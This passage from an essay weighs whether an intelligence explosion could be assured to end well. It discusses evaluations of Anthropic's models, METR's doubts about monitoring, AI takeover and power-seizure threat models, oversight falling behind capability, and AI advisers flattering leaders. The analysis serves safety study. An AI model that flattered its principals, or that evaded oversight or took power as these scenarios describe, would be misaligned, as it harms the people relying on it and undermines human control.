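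Training the model directly on cases like those in the test was less successful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test might have concluded that the model had the right values, so a measured 99% retention rate could also be too optimistic.

Anthropic later sounded less hopeful. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because some methods can work well even though most don't. But an intelligence explosion would put AI systems in situations very unlike their training, so this weakness matters a great deal.

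Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

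An explosion would remove the protection that METR relied on most. In METR's reasoning, more capable models are a reason for more concern, whereas they would be reassuring if intelligence reliably brought good values. The review shows that in 2026 an expert evaluator with unusual access could not confidently rule out bad goals in Anthropic's existing models, which should be easier to examine than their distant successors. It doesn't show that the models had such goals.

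### Leaving the rest to an aligned superintelligence

According to a common argument, aligning superintelligence is the only preparation people need to make. If a superintelligence is misaligned and takes over, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can deal with new weapons, inequality and everything else far better than people can.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought accept part of this. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, a company that spends heavily on searching for drugs by hand will gain only a short head start. They also think people can mostly put off preparing for nanotechnology. But they argue that some decisions will come too early to hand over.

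Before superintelligence arrives, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, people couldn't ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that as well. Forethought's researchers expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, since AI can take power more easily with help from people who already have some.

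This example also shows that alignment and benevolence are different. A superintelligence perfectly aligned with its users would help them rule everyone else if they wanted to.

Other opportunities will close early. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons and may agree on new rules for using space by around 2027. The last major space agreement has been in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so decisions made before superintelligence could still apply long after it arrives.

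Some agreements are only possible while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. If a country values resources according to their square root, so that the first gains matter most, it would value the guaranteed fifth about 45% as much as the whole, and the gamble only 20% as much. After one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

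People and institutions also need time to make decisions. If countries take two years to negotiate a treaty while technology advances ten times as fast as before, 20 years' worth of progress at the old rate will occur during the negotiations. The 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if it had unfolded ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, wrote that if the American government had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

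A defender can reply that AI advisers will speed up decisions too, and that they may be good enough to help well before anyone builds a superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this could make a big difference. But today's procurement and data-protection rules often prevent leaders from using such advisers. Leaders also have to be willing to hear advice they dislike, and politicians often choose human advisers for their loyalty. An AI system that flatters its users might only make leaders more confident in their mistakes.

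An aligned superintelligence would inherit a world partly fixed by earlier decisions, including decisions about who controls it. This does not mean that people should try to solve every future problem in advance.

### Oversight that falls behind without an explosion

If a runaway process makes a good outcome hard to assure, people could try to prevent it by moving AI researchers from capability research to safety. Li and colleagues calculate that, with the central estimates that put the returns ratio *r* at 1.386, companies could turn runaway growth into ordinary exponential growth by moving 47% of AI labour away from capability research by the time capability had risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it had risen a thousandfold.

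But this would not necessarily keep AI under control. Li and colleagues give an example, with simpler numbers, in which capability grows exponentially and a rising share of AI labour goes into overseeing AI. Oversight research gets harder so quickly that doubling the labour spent on it eventually produces only half a doubling in its quality. If capability, *A*, and oversight, *S*, both start at 1, their equations give

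S² = 2A − 4√A + 3

| Capability | Share of AI labour spent on oversight | Oversight | Oversight relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.7 | 43% |
| 100 | 90% | 12.8 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 140 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,413 | 0.14% |

By the last row, almost all AI labour goes into oversight, but oversight has still fallen far behind. Runaway growth never occurs.

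The result depends on the assumed difficulty of oversight research, which nobody has measured. If doubling the labour eventually produced two doublings of oversight instead of half a doubling, oversight would outpace capability. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how productive this research is as well as how much companies spend on it. They also warn that the ratio in the last column may not show whether oversight is good enough. Where results are easy to check, as with proofs, oversight may not need to grow as fast as capability.

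### What a guarantee would have to cover

The critics' point is that guaranteeing a benevolent outcome requires specifying the process that leads to it and showing that every way the process could go ends well. Nobody has specified an intelligence explosion in this much detail. We don't know how many generations it would take, how fast they would follow one another or who would build them.

Defenders have a good answer to the concern about the number of generations. If someone could prove that every system passes its goals on to its successor intact, the thousandth system would have the same goals as the first. Mathematicians use this method to prove statements about all whole numbers without checking each one. The proof would hold for any number of generations, however long they took. Yudkowsky's interest in proofs therefore makes sense, since a 99% chance of passing on the goals intact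 in each generation gives no such protection.

Without a proof, speed matters because checking takes time. If an audit takes three months and the generation time has fallen to two weeks, developers will have built about six more generations before the first audit ends. Christiano's kind of repair would then depend on AI systems checking one another, and those systems might share the same flaw.

Even a proof of safety would cover only systems built in the approved way, so the number of developers would still matter. If five developers each had an independent 95% chance of building a safe superintelligence, the chance that all five succeeded would be about 77%. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told designers to plan for the possibility that one unfriendly system among millions could severely damage humanity. Under that assumption, a guarantee would have to cover every developer in the world,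 including careless and hostile ones.

His default scenario avoided this difficulty because in it a single system improves itself so quickly that it gains nearly absolute physical power and could stop dangerous rivals from appearing. Assuring a benevolent outcome therefore requires both a good design and an explosion that happens in one system. The second requirement is among the most doubtful parts of the single-event view.

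Developers might give a more modest assurance that one system will not take certain actions in a certain setting for a fixed period. They could specify what this covers, and auditors could check it. But it would be much weaker than a promise that AI will look after people once an intelligence explosion is over.

### Is catastrophe any more certain?

The same reasoning applies to people who are certain that things will go badly, because they are also predicting the outcome of a process that nobody can describe in detail. Yudkowsky, for example, no longer expects superintelligence to be good. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth.

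Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them is not. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go, and an amateur playing a top chess program can predict that it will win without knowing which moves it will make. They argue that training gives AI systems strange preferences that developers neither intended nor understand. Very few of those preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people, and a superintelligence would be able to get what it wanted.

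Uncertainty about the details of an intelligence explosion is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, and it weakens promises of a good outcome more than warnings of catastrophe. A good outcome requires every powerful system to behave well enough, while a catastrophe might require only one that doesn't. If there are more developers or more generations of systems than people expect, a promise of safety usually becomes less believable and a warning becomes more so.

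But the ice melts because almost every possible arrangement of the molecules leads to the same result. For the comparison with AI to hold, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that almost every way of training a superintelligence would give it preferences that are fatal to people, and that nobody would correct it in time. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show this, because it is only the claim that such preferences are possible. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can test early systems, change their methods and sometimes stop.

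Anthropic's experiments are slight evidence against certainty, since they show that training sometimes carries over to situations it didn't include. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that good behaviour in models too weak to take over is little evidence of how models strong enough to do so would behave, and METR's review gives them some support. Their argument is a strong reason to treat the risk as high, but it would justify certainty only if people had no realistic chance of finding better methods before someone built a superintelligence. Their claim covers only methods like today's and leaves open what would happen with better ones.
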